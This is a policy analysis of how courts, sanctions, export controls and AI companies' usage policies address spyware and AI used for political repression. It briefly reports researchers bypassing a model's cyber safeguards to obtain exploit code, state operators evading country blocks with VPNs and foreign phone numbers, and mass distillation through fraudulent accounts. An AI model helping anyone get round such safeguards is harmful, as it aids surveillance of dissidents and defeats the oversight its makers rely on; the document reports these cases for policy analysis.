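NSO first claimed immunity, arguing that the American law that protects foreign states from most lawsuits should also cover a private firm that works for them. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2021, holding that only bodies that meet the law's definition of a "foreign state" can claim immunity under it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that a win for NSO could have given spyware firms almost complete protection in US courts. It could also have protected any other contractor that carries out surveillance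 for a foreign government, including one that uses AI.

In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer crime laws as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. One of NSO's servers had sent messages through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in one month. The finding on the terms of service may interest AI companies, whose usage policies are similar contracts. But NSO had also hacked WhatsApp, whereas a police officer who asks a chatbot to draft a smear breaks the company's rules without hacking anything.

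In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation for the cost of dealing with the attack, not for the harm to the people whose phones NSO's customers had read. It added $167.3 million in punitive damages, about 376 times as much. Hamilton ruled that the punitive damages were excessive (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). She limited them to nine times the compensation, or $4,002,471, which brought the total to $4,447,190.

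The permanent injunction in the October 2025 ruling was more dangerous to NSO than the $4 million in damages. It forbids the company to develop, use or sell any technology that interacts with WhatsApp without permission, or to create WhatsApp accounts, even through an intermediary. It also orders NSO to destroy code that depends on the service. A spyware firm can cover $4 million with one or two contracts, but it cannot easily replace access to an app that billions of people use. NSO told the court that the injunction could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*.

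In November 2025 NSO appealed the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, partly because she thought the company unlikely to win, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). In May 2026 eleven organisations backed WhatsApp in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), and the Knight Institute, a free speech institute at Columbia University, filed its own brief. The two sides were still exchanging arguments when the institute last updated its case page, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

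### Proving a breach

On 8 June 2026 Meta told Hamilton that NSO had begun to violate the injunction "almost immediately". It asked for fines that would rise until NSO obeyed (The Wire, *Meta says NSO continued Pegasus operations despite WhatsApp injunction*, 2026). Meta said it had stopped an attempt to trick fewer than ten users, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon, into clicking malicious links (Jungco, *Meta*, 2026). It said it had also found 23 new WhatsApp accounts that it attributed to NSO.

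The evidence came from a single witness, a Meta investigator, who said that the accounts had technical and behavioural signatures that Meta associated with NSO's testing, such as registration patterns and links to servers the company was known to control. He did not say what the signatures were, because Meta feared that the details would help spyware makers avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt because Meta had not proved a breach of the injunction by "clear and convincing evidence". She did not find that NSO had obeyed it. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes her as saying that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail.

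Krapiva said that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That overstates the risk, because courts can sometimes examine sensitive evidence without making it public, and Meta could bring a stronger motion. Still, companies can face a choice between exposing sensitive evidence and giving up a case. Apple dropped its suit against NSO in September 2024 because it risked exposing vital security information. AI companies would face the same choice if they sued over accounts they attribute to states.

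Who operates the spyware also affects who is liable. NSO has always said that only its customers run Pegasus and that it cannot see what they collect. WhatsApp argued in court that NSO ran the system itself. In December 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that NSO "had full access" to material that the previous government had gathered with Pegasus, some of it from his own communications. Starks (2026) reported in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that NSO did not answer requests for comment. Tusk offered no proof in his post, and he is a political rival of the people he accuses. Amnesty International's claim is better supported. It concluded from NSO's internal documents that the company runs the delivery servers and monitors customers' systems. This would make NSO a participant in the surveillance as well as the supplier of the spyware,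 but it does not show that NSO reads the stolen messages.

### Other people in court

WhatsApp could afford seven years of litigation, but most targets of spyware cannot, and they also have to persuade an American judge to hear their case. Journalists in El Salvador sued NSO in California after Pegasus was found on their iPhones, but in March 2024 a judge dismissed the case because he thought the court was an inconvenient place for a dispute between Salvadorans and Israeli companies. A divided appeals court told him to reconsider, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit revives El Salvador journalists' suit against Israeli spyware firm* (2025).

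Firms can also use the courts against their critics. Appin got an Indian court to order Reuters to take down an investigation into Appin's hacking business. Other publications removed or cut their coverage after legal threats, but Techdirt, which had written about the takedown, refused a similar demand. Reuters eventually persuaded the court to reverse its order, and the article went back online.

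Criminal law can reach officials who used spyware, which no American blacklist has done. On 1 December 2026 Polish prosecutors said that they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, alleged that a former national prosecutor had received weekly reports on the private conversations of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and critic of the former ruling party. He also named the deputy prime minister and two members of Tusk's family as targets. Poland's government accepts that the country's own services did the spying, so the case ranks at the top of the scale, though the charges against individuals remain unproven. Such prosecutions usually have to wait until the government that ordered the surveillance has lost power.

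### Promises between governments

In March 2023, days after Biden signed the executive order, the United States and ten other countries pledged in a joint statement to limit their own agencies' use of commercial spyware and to prevent exports to buyers likely to misuse it. The statement had 23 signatories by early 2025, according to CyberScoop.

Britain and France began a second effort, the Pall Mall Process, in 2024. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a term that includes spyware, software flaws for sale and hackers for hire. The code of practice for states that the Pall Mall Process (2025) produced asks governments to:

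- consider the risk of internal repression when they license exports, and limit each licence to a specific user and purpose
- assess their own suppliers' respect for human rights, and look into excluding irresponsible ones from government contracts
- identify penalties for people who profit from misuse, such as prosecution and financial or travel restrictions
- use such tools themselves only where necessary for lawful purposes, under independent review
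- give victims a way to seek redress, and find ways to protect researchers from intimidating lawsuits

The code is voluntary, and many of its clauses commit governments only to "exploring opportunities". It had 25 supporters in late April 2025, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and later reached 27. Greece, Hungary and Poland also signed, although all three have had spyware scandals. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, notes that Israel and India, where many of the vendors are, have not joined, and neither has Spain. According to Bromley and Maletta, 43 states have committed in some form to using export controls against the misuse of surveillance tools, and 68 per cent of the makers they identified are in those states.

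In November 2026, 14 governments adopted a second set of guidelines, this time for companies. They included the United States but were a minority of the 43 countries that had sent representatives, according to Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. The guidelines ask firms to vet customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, but they include no penalties. Access Now had wanted a mandatory "kill switch" that would let a vendor shut its product down remotely, according to Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, told Starks that governments have no clear way to track what each of them is doing.

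Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, made a more basic objection to Panagiotopoulos, that the process moves governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. Her criticism has some force, because a code for responsible use assumes that governments will use spyware. But around 100 countries have bought such tools, according to British intelligence, and governments that have signed nothing use them too. Some critics fear that a firm such as NSO could use the process to restore its reputation. Diplomats reply that the organisers will not consult firms that are under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating countries. If so, a firm that persuades Washington to delist it may also remove one obstacle to being consulted.

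### Sanctions or export controls

Fidler argues that sanctions are better suited to the spyware trade than export controls are. Export rules have to define a technology, and defining intrusion software took years of dispute. Sanctions target a person or firm that has done harm, so they don't restrict security researchers. They also apply to vendors that supply their product as an online service.

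Her preferred tool is the Magnitsky programme, named after a Russian whistleblower who died in detention. It lets the United States freeze the assets of people responsible for serious human rights abuses and refuse them entry. It also covers anyone who gave an abuser "technological support". Fidler works through an example from Egypt:

1. Officials establish an abuse. Egypt arrested friends and relatives of Ahmed Eltantawy, an opposition politician with presidential ambitions.
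2. They identify who was responsible, in this case the State Security Agency, and would normally sanction it first.
3. They connect a vendor to the abuse. Citizen Lab concluded that the Egyptian government had targeted Eltantawy with Predator.
4. They show that the vendor gave material support, by supplying the spyware that helped the agency.

The fourth step can be easy. Fidler found at least seven cases in which Treasury sanctioned someone as a supporter, including a sanctioned man's horse trainer, without addressing what that person knew. If officials treated vendors the same way, a spyware firm could not avoid sanctions by not asking what its customers do.

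The third step is the hardest because investigators may prove that a government hacked a journalist and that someone killed her without being able to prove that the hack led to the killing. In Eltantawy's case, Fidler has to assume that the spyware furthered the arrests. AI would often make this step harder, because a smear written by a language model leaves no trace on the target's phone. The second step is politically difficult, since it would mean calling a partner such as Egypt a human rights abuser. Fidler suggests sanctioning the vendor alone, which the programme's rules appear to allow.

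Treasury did sanction Intellexa alone, but it used a different legal power, meant for cyber threats to the United States. The Biden administration stressed that spyware had targeted more than 50 American officials. This approach avoided an argument with Egypt, but it made the case against the firm depend heavily on the danger to Americans, so a vendor that spies only on other countries' dissidents might escape sanctions.

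The strongest objection to sanctions is that they last only as long as one government wants them. A new administration lifted part of the Intellexa sanctions less than two years after the first were imposed, and nobody outside Treasury could check the reasons. Export licensing can also serve political ends rather than human rights. Israel, as Fidler notes, refused spyware licences for Ukraine and Estonia under Russian pressure. Licensing is also slower and weaker than sanctions, but dozens of governments run licensing systems under shared lists, so one election cannot undo them all.

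Other governments could also sanction spyware makers. At least seven countries and the EU have laws like the Magnitsky Act, and Bromley and Maletta think the EU could take the lead if the United States steps back. EU sanctions have so far restricted exports to certain countries, while American ones have targeted the makers of spyware. All 27 member states would have to agree before the EU could sanction a maker, so Greece, Spain, Hungary and Poland, which Fidler says have all used spyware on domestic opposition groups, would each have a veto.

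## Whether export controls can reach AI models

Sanctions can punish a firm without defining what it sells, but an export licence has to cover an item, and with AI that item is not obvious. Suppose a security officer abroad uses an American language model to profile a list of critics. The export could be the chips that run the model, the trained model itself, access to a model that stays on its maker's servers, or only the text the model returns. Export rules treat these four very differently.

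### What a licensing officer would ask

Kolja Brockmann, who studies dual-use trade at SIPRI, has examined how export control lists could apply to AI. An entry on a list covers a device and, separately, the software and "technology" that go with it. Technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals. Training data and trained models could count as either software or technology.

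If a control list does not describe a piece of software, officials ask whether it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. For technology, they ask whether it is "required", meaning the listed item depends on it for the performance or functions that put the item on the list.

Suppose a company sells a foreign police force an internet surveillance system, a type of product on the control lists partly because it can map a person's contacts. The company has trained a model to work out those contacts from intercepted traffic, and the system cannot do this without it. That model probably meets both tests. The system might also use a general language model to turn its findings into a readable report. The police may value the report as much as the map, but the language model meets neither test, because its makers built it for general use, and without it the system would still do everything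 that put it on the lists.

Between those two extremes, Brockmann suggests looking at how the developers built the model. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would hardly ever count as "required". Training data reveals more about its makers' purpose as they select and label it. For example, posts copied from a social network could serve many projects, but marking each one "loyal" or "hostile" narrows their use. Some governments apply both tests more strictly than others, so a model may need a licence in one country but not in another.

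Software "in the public domain" is generally exempt from the lists, as is most published research, and this exemption covers open-weight models. Once a company publishes a model's weights online, a foreign police force can download them without anyone applying for a licence. American rules have a similar exception for widely disseminated software, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects to the free-speech guarantee in the US constitution. The exception protects much ordinary science, but it also covers the kind of model a careful security service would choose, because the maker cannot see how anyone uses it. A firm that privately retrains an open-weight model to pick out dissidents and sells the result should lose the exemption, since its version was never public.

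Catch-all controls do not cover general language models used for repression. Those Brockmann describes apply to unlisted software for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. The EU's extra rule for repression covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance, which excludes a general language model.

### Chips

Chips are the easiest of the four to control because they are physical goods from a few suppliers. Until June 2026, export control law applied to AI almost entirely through chip licences, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the American restrictions with helping to keep US firms ahead of Chinese ones, although the Chinese firms are finding ways around the restrictions.

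Chip controls are meant to slow down companies that train the largest models, but running a trained model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card. A model of that size can sort posts by topic and write insults in bulk. Chip controls may leave the best Chinese open-weight models somewhat weaker than they would otherwise be, but these tasks do not need the best model.

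### Model weights

Weights fit export law better than any other part of a model because they are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put the weights of some models on the US control list and capped chip exports by country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying the rule had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, no list entry written for weights is now in use.

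The rule probably would not have helped many dissidents. Companies that keep their weights secret have strong commercial reasons not to send them abroad, and customers of a hosted model never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would mainly affect the AI companies' own foreign employees, who may handle the weights at work. It could matter in one case, if a company installed its closed model on a foreign security service's machines. The company could then no longer see how the service used the model, and the licensing decision would be the last chance for anyone outside to object.

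### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US government tried for the first time to control access to a hosted model. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department.

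It was an is-informed letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a named export and takes effect without public rule-making. The department had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This one required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model to any foreign person, anywhere. That included people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that breaking the order would bring financial and civil penalties.

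Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that evening that the company was disabling both models for all customers. It could not block only foreigners because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the restriction also applied to any product that sent requests to the two models in the background.

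The order was meant to protect security, not to prevent the repression of dissent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, as Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The order would have stopped a Belarusian policeman from profiling critics with Fable, but only because he was a foreigner, and the critics would have lost access too. If Anthropic had been able to tell its American users from its foreign ones, an American agent could have kept using the model to profile protesters in Minneapolis.

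Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight other models, all weaker and one of them Chinese, had produced the same demonstration in its tests. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted. If so, the order had taken the capability away from law-abiding customers while others could still get it.

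The department eased the rule on 26 June with a second letter, which let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Tech Policy Press called export controls a "blunt tool" and thought the new letter settled little about their use. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) also records, and Anthropic restored access the next day. It had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests.

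Anthropic also made several promises to the government that day, including one to share its threat reports before publishing them. Those reports could cover American agencies, though Anthropic did not say that officials could ask for changes.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Harvard Law Review finds the second provision an odd choice for an order that covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians, and notes that the department never explained what military intelligence uses the models would have.

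Export controls are difficult to apply to the use of a hosted model. Under the regulations, an export happens when someone sends an item out of the country, or when someone inside the country releases technology or source code to a foreign person (a "deemed export"). A person who uses Fable types a question and receives text, while the weights, architecture and source code stay where they are.

The department's past statements support the view that this is not an export. In a 2016 rule it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release either. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which officials held that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or code changes hands. Companies have relied for years on those opinions, which were still on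 the department's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the department does not already have that power.

The best argument on the government's side rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Enough access can amount to a partial copy. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing* (2026), Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba did this to Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. The counterargument in Harvard Law Review is a comparison to ordinary programs, which customers receive in a form that only a computer can readily use. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from such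 a program, yet the regulations expressly exclude handing over the program from the definition of a deemed export.

That answer seems right about the text of the rules, though 29 million exchanges is more than a theoretical possibility. Even if the government won this argument, dissidents would benefit little. Distillation is a reason to restrict customers who copy a model on an industrial scale, but a police officer who has a chatbot write a report on one petitioner is not copying the model.

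Treasury sanctions might suit hosted models better, since American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Harvard Law Review doubts that sanctions law could have supported the June order, partly because Congress has barred the president from using that law to restrict "informational materials". A litigant has argued that the models and their answers are such materials. An order against a single named security agency would be easier to defend legally than one against every foreigner, though it could face the same objection.

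No court has decided any of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued to overturn the directive. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and it said losing the models had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane (2026).

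Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export control at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the letter had needed no review by other departments, and that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). The department had restricted an American company's model within three days of its release. But by July it had not added any foreign buyers to its blacklist, the Entity List, since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

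### A single output

Rozenshtein raises the possibility that a model's answer is itself an export. American rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explains to a foreigner how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation may therefore need a licence, even though the model itself is not transferred.

Most repressive uses would fall outside this rule, because a smear, an insult or a summary of someone's posts does not help anyone build a controlled item. Code is the exception, since some of what Claude wrote for the consultant in Mali, or for the Iranian operator who built malware, might fall under the list entries for spyware or communications monitoring if the programs met the technical descriptions.

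Licensing offices could not handle the volume if every answer from a model needed a licence. At the S2T operator's rate of about 25 posts a request, profiling the people who wrote 10,000 posts takes 400 answers, which is more than the 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items that all EU governments together received in 2024. Nobody could apply for a licence for a text that does not exist yet, either. Only the company that hosts the model can police its outputs, because this has to happen while the model is running.

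### China's draft controls

China has distinguished between a model and access to it more clearly than the United States has. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft revision of its catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. The previous revision, in July 2025, added battery manufacturing, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

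Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a Chinese state media article, reports that China's draft controls would ban the export of core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government work. Exporting less sensitive items, such as voiceprint recognition, would require permission. The draft applies when a company transfers a restricted model or deploys it on servers abroad, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

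The controls also exclude technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports are not fully exempt, but the ministry offers them simplified licensing. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and the Chinese AI company MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Registration looks like a formality so far, though AsiaOne also mentions a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

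Beijing's stated aims are to protect national security and prevent misuse, for example by AI systems that write and alter malware on their own. These aims have little to do with repression, as the listing of voiceprint recognition shows. Mali's platform identifies people by their voices, and a Chinese company might need permission under the new catalogue to sell such a system to a foreign intelligence service. But officials would consider whether the sale gave away valuable Chinese technology, and they might well approve the sale of an older version to a friendly government.

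### Five cases against the controls

The usefulness of export controls depends on how a state gets its tools. The table lists five kinds of case, with an example of each and what current evidence shows about its link to a state.

| Case | Link to a state | Control that might apply | Would it have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police running open-weight models locally: teams in China that reportedly tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | Top or middle step, but only the user's word for the trials | None on the models; US controls on chips | No |
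| A state body or its contractor using a hosted model through a disguised connection: Iranian propaganda operations behind VPNs | Top or middle step, on Anthropic's assessment | A licence for access, if access is an export; sanctions | Only if the company saw through the disguise |
| Deepfakes from free image tools: the sexual images of Carmen Lau, if AI made them | Lowest step | None, since free public software is exempt | No |
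| Face recognition sold abroad: the Russian system Polyface in Georgia | Top step for the fines; a strong inference for the software | An export licence, if lists covered face recognition; sanctions on the maker | Yes, with a different seller's government |
| A government using a supplier in its own country: ICE and Clearview AI | Top step | None, since nothing leaves the country | No |

Export controls fail most completely in the first case, in which Chinese police used Chinese models whose weights anyone could download. American weights would have been just as easy to get, as they were for the group that built a social media monitoring tool around Meta's Llama.

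The second case is less hopeless because there is a company in the middle, but that company still has to know who the customer is. Anthropic identified the three Iranian operations from what their staff typed, after they had already been using the service. A licence rule would have made it illegal for Anthropic to serve them, but it would not have made them easier to detect. A rule based on countries could also have been avoided legally. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Current export law permits this, even though the Pentagon lists the parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military. A licence rule would push companies to check customers' identity more strictly, and that may be its main value here.

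It is not known whether AI was involved in making the images of Lau, or which tool was used. A forger who needs only a few pictures can use any free tool or an old copy of Photoshop.

A licensing office could have examined the contract, product, upgrades and training in Georgia's case, but that office would have been in Moscow. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so if its members had listed face recognition, Papillon would have needed permission from the Russian government, which seems very unlikely to have refused. Sanctions have not stopped the trade either. Export controls would have a better chance of working through the Japanese and European connections in Georgia's system. If face recognition had been listed, officials in Tokyo would have had to consider what else the police might do with NEC's technology.

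Export law does not apply when ICE buys software from Clearview AI, however the agency uses it, because both the seller and the buyer are American. It also does not apply when China's police buy from the many Chinese firms that supply them. This is a large gap, because most repression is domestic and the governments that do most of it can often buy from companies at home. Export controls can affect such sales only indirectly, by denying those companies foreign parts.

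### Where a licence still fits

Export controls still work for AI, or could, wherever a seller supplies a product to a foreign buyer, as happens in much of the surveillance trade. A police force in a small country rarely builds its own system from open-weight models. It usually buys one, along with installation, training and technical support. Mali's intelligence service still needed a consultant, even though he had a capable chatbot to help him.

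In such sales, export controls should apply to the finished system, such as the package in S2T's brochure. Whether that package ran on Claude, Llama or the vendor's own model would make little difference to a targeted journalist, or to a licensing officer, who could judge the package by its functions and the customer by its record. Controlling the finished system also gets around the public-domain exemption, because the vendor sells a private product even when the model it runs on is free.

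The spyware record suggests that some AI vendors would move abroad to avoid export controls. The Atlantic Council cites QuaDream, an Israeli spyware firm that set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers when export controls at home hindered it. An AI vendor has even less to relocate, perhaps a few engineers and a rented server. Moving costs money, though, and a police ministry may be wary of a supplier that relocates. Investors dislike both the expense and the risk of losing customers. A licence requirement would probably reduce the trade without ending it, much as has happened with spyware.

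Export controls would be as hard to enforce on AI models as on any other software that can be downloaded across a border. Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

### New list entries and a test based on repression

Brockmann proposes adding specific sensitive AI technologies, such as face recognition, to the control lists, either through Wassenaar or at EU level. The entry should include technical parameters for the software and models, so that exporters can tell whether their products are covered. A workable definition seems possible, since an entry limited to software that searches for strangers would not cover the face recognition in phones and passport gates. Adding the entry through Wassenaar would require Russia's consent, so the EU list is the more realistic place to start.

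Language models are much harder to put on a control list. A definition based on what a model can do would catch every capable model, since they can all sort posts by political leaning. Brockmann accepts that licensing all widely useful models and data would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The dispute over intrusion software, a far narrower class of programs, took years to settle. An entry could instead describe purpose-built products, such as a system that collects posts, scores their authors for political risk and sends alerts to the authorities. A vendor might then split the product into innocent-looking parts or sell it as brand monitoring.

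A catch-all control avoids the problem of definition because it depends on the buyer. Brockmann suggests that governments widen their military end-use controls to cover high-risk destinations and users where AI models might be used for grave human rights violations. An exporter would then need a licence to supply any AI system to, say, the interior ministry of a listed country. The rule would barely affect security researchers and ordinary customers. It would cover Azerbaijan's police and their contractors equally, provided officials kept the list of contractors up to date.

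The threshold for an AI catch-all needs care. Under Brockmann's wording, violations must be "systematic and grave", which fits the mass detention of Uyghurs. It less clearly fits a fine of 5,000 lari for standing in a road, or thousands of false complaints that get a critic's account restricted, although both can silence people. The EU's arms export rules now let officials consider whether an item might "facilitate" repression, and an AI catch-all could borrow that word. But a looser threshold would make exporters guess more about their customers, and the EU's existing catch-all, which has a stricter threshold, has gone years without a known use.

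Such a rule would also have to cover online access, or vendors would avoid it by keeping the system on their own servers. The Remote Access Security Act would cover online access in the United States, but only to technology that the department already controls, so it would not by itself reach a general language model. Adding a new ground for is-informed letters would be quicker. If officials can send one because military intelligence might use a model, Congress could also let them send one because a secret police force is using it.

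The events of June show the risks of that idea. Commerce acted in secret, without consulting other departments, and reversed its decision after 18 days. A power to cut off foreigners by nationality also cuts off exiles, who use the same tools to translate testimony and run campaigns. Teacher Li's team would have lost access to Fable on the same evening as the officers trying to silence him. A rule would have to name the agencies and contractors it targets and give reasons that a court could check.

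The Atlantic Council proposes extending checks beyond the named company to its subsidiaries, resellers and investors, and tracking the people who run them, since spyware founders tend to reappear under new company names. It also wants allied governments to join in, because rules that bind only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do little if Chinese laboratories can supply the same capability. Repression is harder to limit this way than cyberattacks, because a police force that wants to sort its critics' posts can use last year's model. The allies would therefore also have to include the countries that make those models.

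## How AI companies detect and refuse repressive uses

An export office judges a sale before anyone knows what the buyer will do. A company that hosts a model can see what the customer asks for and stop answering. A customer meets the company's controls in roughly this order:

1. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do.
2. Country blocks turn away connections from certain places.
3. Identity checks establish who some of the customers are.
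4. The model refuses some requests.
5. Software and investigators look for suspicious accounts.
6. The company bans the accounts it catches.
7. It publishes a report on some of them.

Companies adopt most of these controls voluntarily and can rewrite them. OpenAI's current rules have been in force only since 20 November 2026.

### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers political repression in the most detail. It forbids customers from tracking people's movements, online activity or associations without their consent, from "unmasking" anonymous writers in order to harass or watch them, and from identifying content "to censor on behalf of a government organization". It also bans building or improving surveillance tools, so the consultant in Mali broke the rules by writing the software, even if he never opened a dossier.

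The wording in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) is broader. Customers may not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private information without authorisation, or interfere with people's human rights. The human rights clause could cover nearly any form of repression, but OpenAI decides what counts as interference. Police and intelligence agencies need the company's approval to use its models for their work.

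Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has one short line on surveillance, which prohibits content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". Google may make exceptions where it thinks the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid harassment and intimidation but do not list surveillance, profiling or censorship among the banned uses. They also allow the Chinese company to report suspected offences to the "competent authorities". That clause may do more to endanger than protect someone in China who uses DeepSeek to draft a petition.

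| Company | Watching individuals | Political repression | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No monitoring or profiling with private data without authorisation | No interference with human rights; police and intelligence use needs approval | No realistic likeness without consent if it could pass as real |
| Anthropic | No tracking without consent, and no building of tools for it | No selecting content for a government to censor | No sexual images without consent; no impersonation that misleads |
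| Google | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No specific clause | No sexual images without consent; no undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive |
| DeepSeek | No specific clause | No specific clause | No pornography; no unlabelled impersonation without consent |

OpenAI's and Google's deepfake rules would apply differently to the same picture. The White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears would have broken OpenAI's rule if someone had made it with OpenAI's tools, because it was realistic, she had not agreed to it, and it passed as genuine. Google's rule on impersonation fits the picture less well, since it showed Levy Armstrong herself. Google would have to rely on its ban on harassing or insulting people.

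*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of these four companies and xAI in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in strictness and detail. It also describes difficulties for researchers in security and the computational social sciences. Someone studying a harassment campaign has to collect and sort many of the same posts as the police, so a rule against profiling could restrict both.

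A usage policy applies only to the company's own service. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence (Ropes & Gray, *DeepSeek*, 2025), which lets anyone use and change the software for any purpose. A police team that runs R1 on its own machines therefore does not need to accept the terms of DeepSeek's chatbot.

### Country blocks and identity checks

OpenAI does not allow access from China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran. According to the Atlantic Council, Google permits its services in Hong Kong, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access there.

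These blocks are easy to get around. Both groups in OpenAI's June report used VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country, and the Iranian propaganda offices that Anthropic caught had added foreign phone numbers. But VPN use can still leave traces. Anthropic found that two of its three linked Chinese "stability maintenance" cases used the same commercial VPN server, and it is now using that finding to look for other accounts.

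A country block also shuts out the government's critics. A journalist in Tehran has to disguise her connection just as the propaganda office does, but she has less money and more to fear if someone notices. The block may therefore keep some critics from using the model, even though the state can get around it with a VPN subscription.

Identity checks try to establish who is connecting. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* describes July 2026 wording in Anthropic's policy, under which some checks may include a live selfie or facial measurements. Another company, Persona, handles the data. The policy covers consumer accounts, not commercial plans.

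Even a reliable identity check would not show whom a user is working for. A passport shows a user's name and nationality, but a Chinese citizen abroad might be a police contractor, a student or an exile the police are looking for. The consultant in Mali could probably have passed such a check under his own name.

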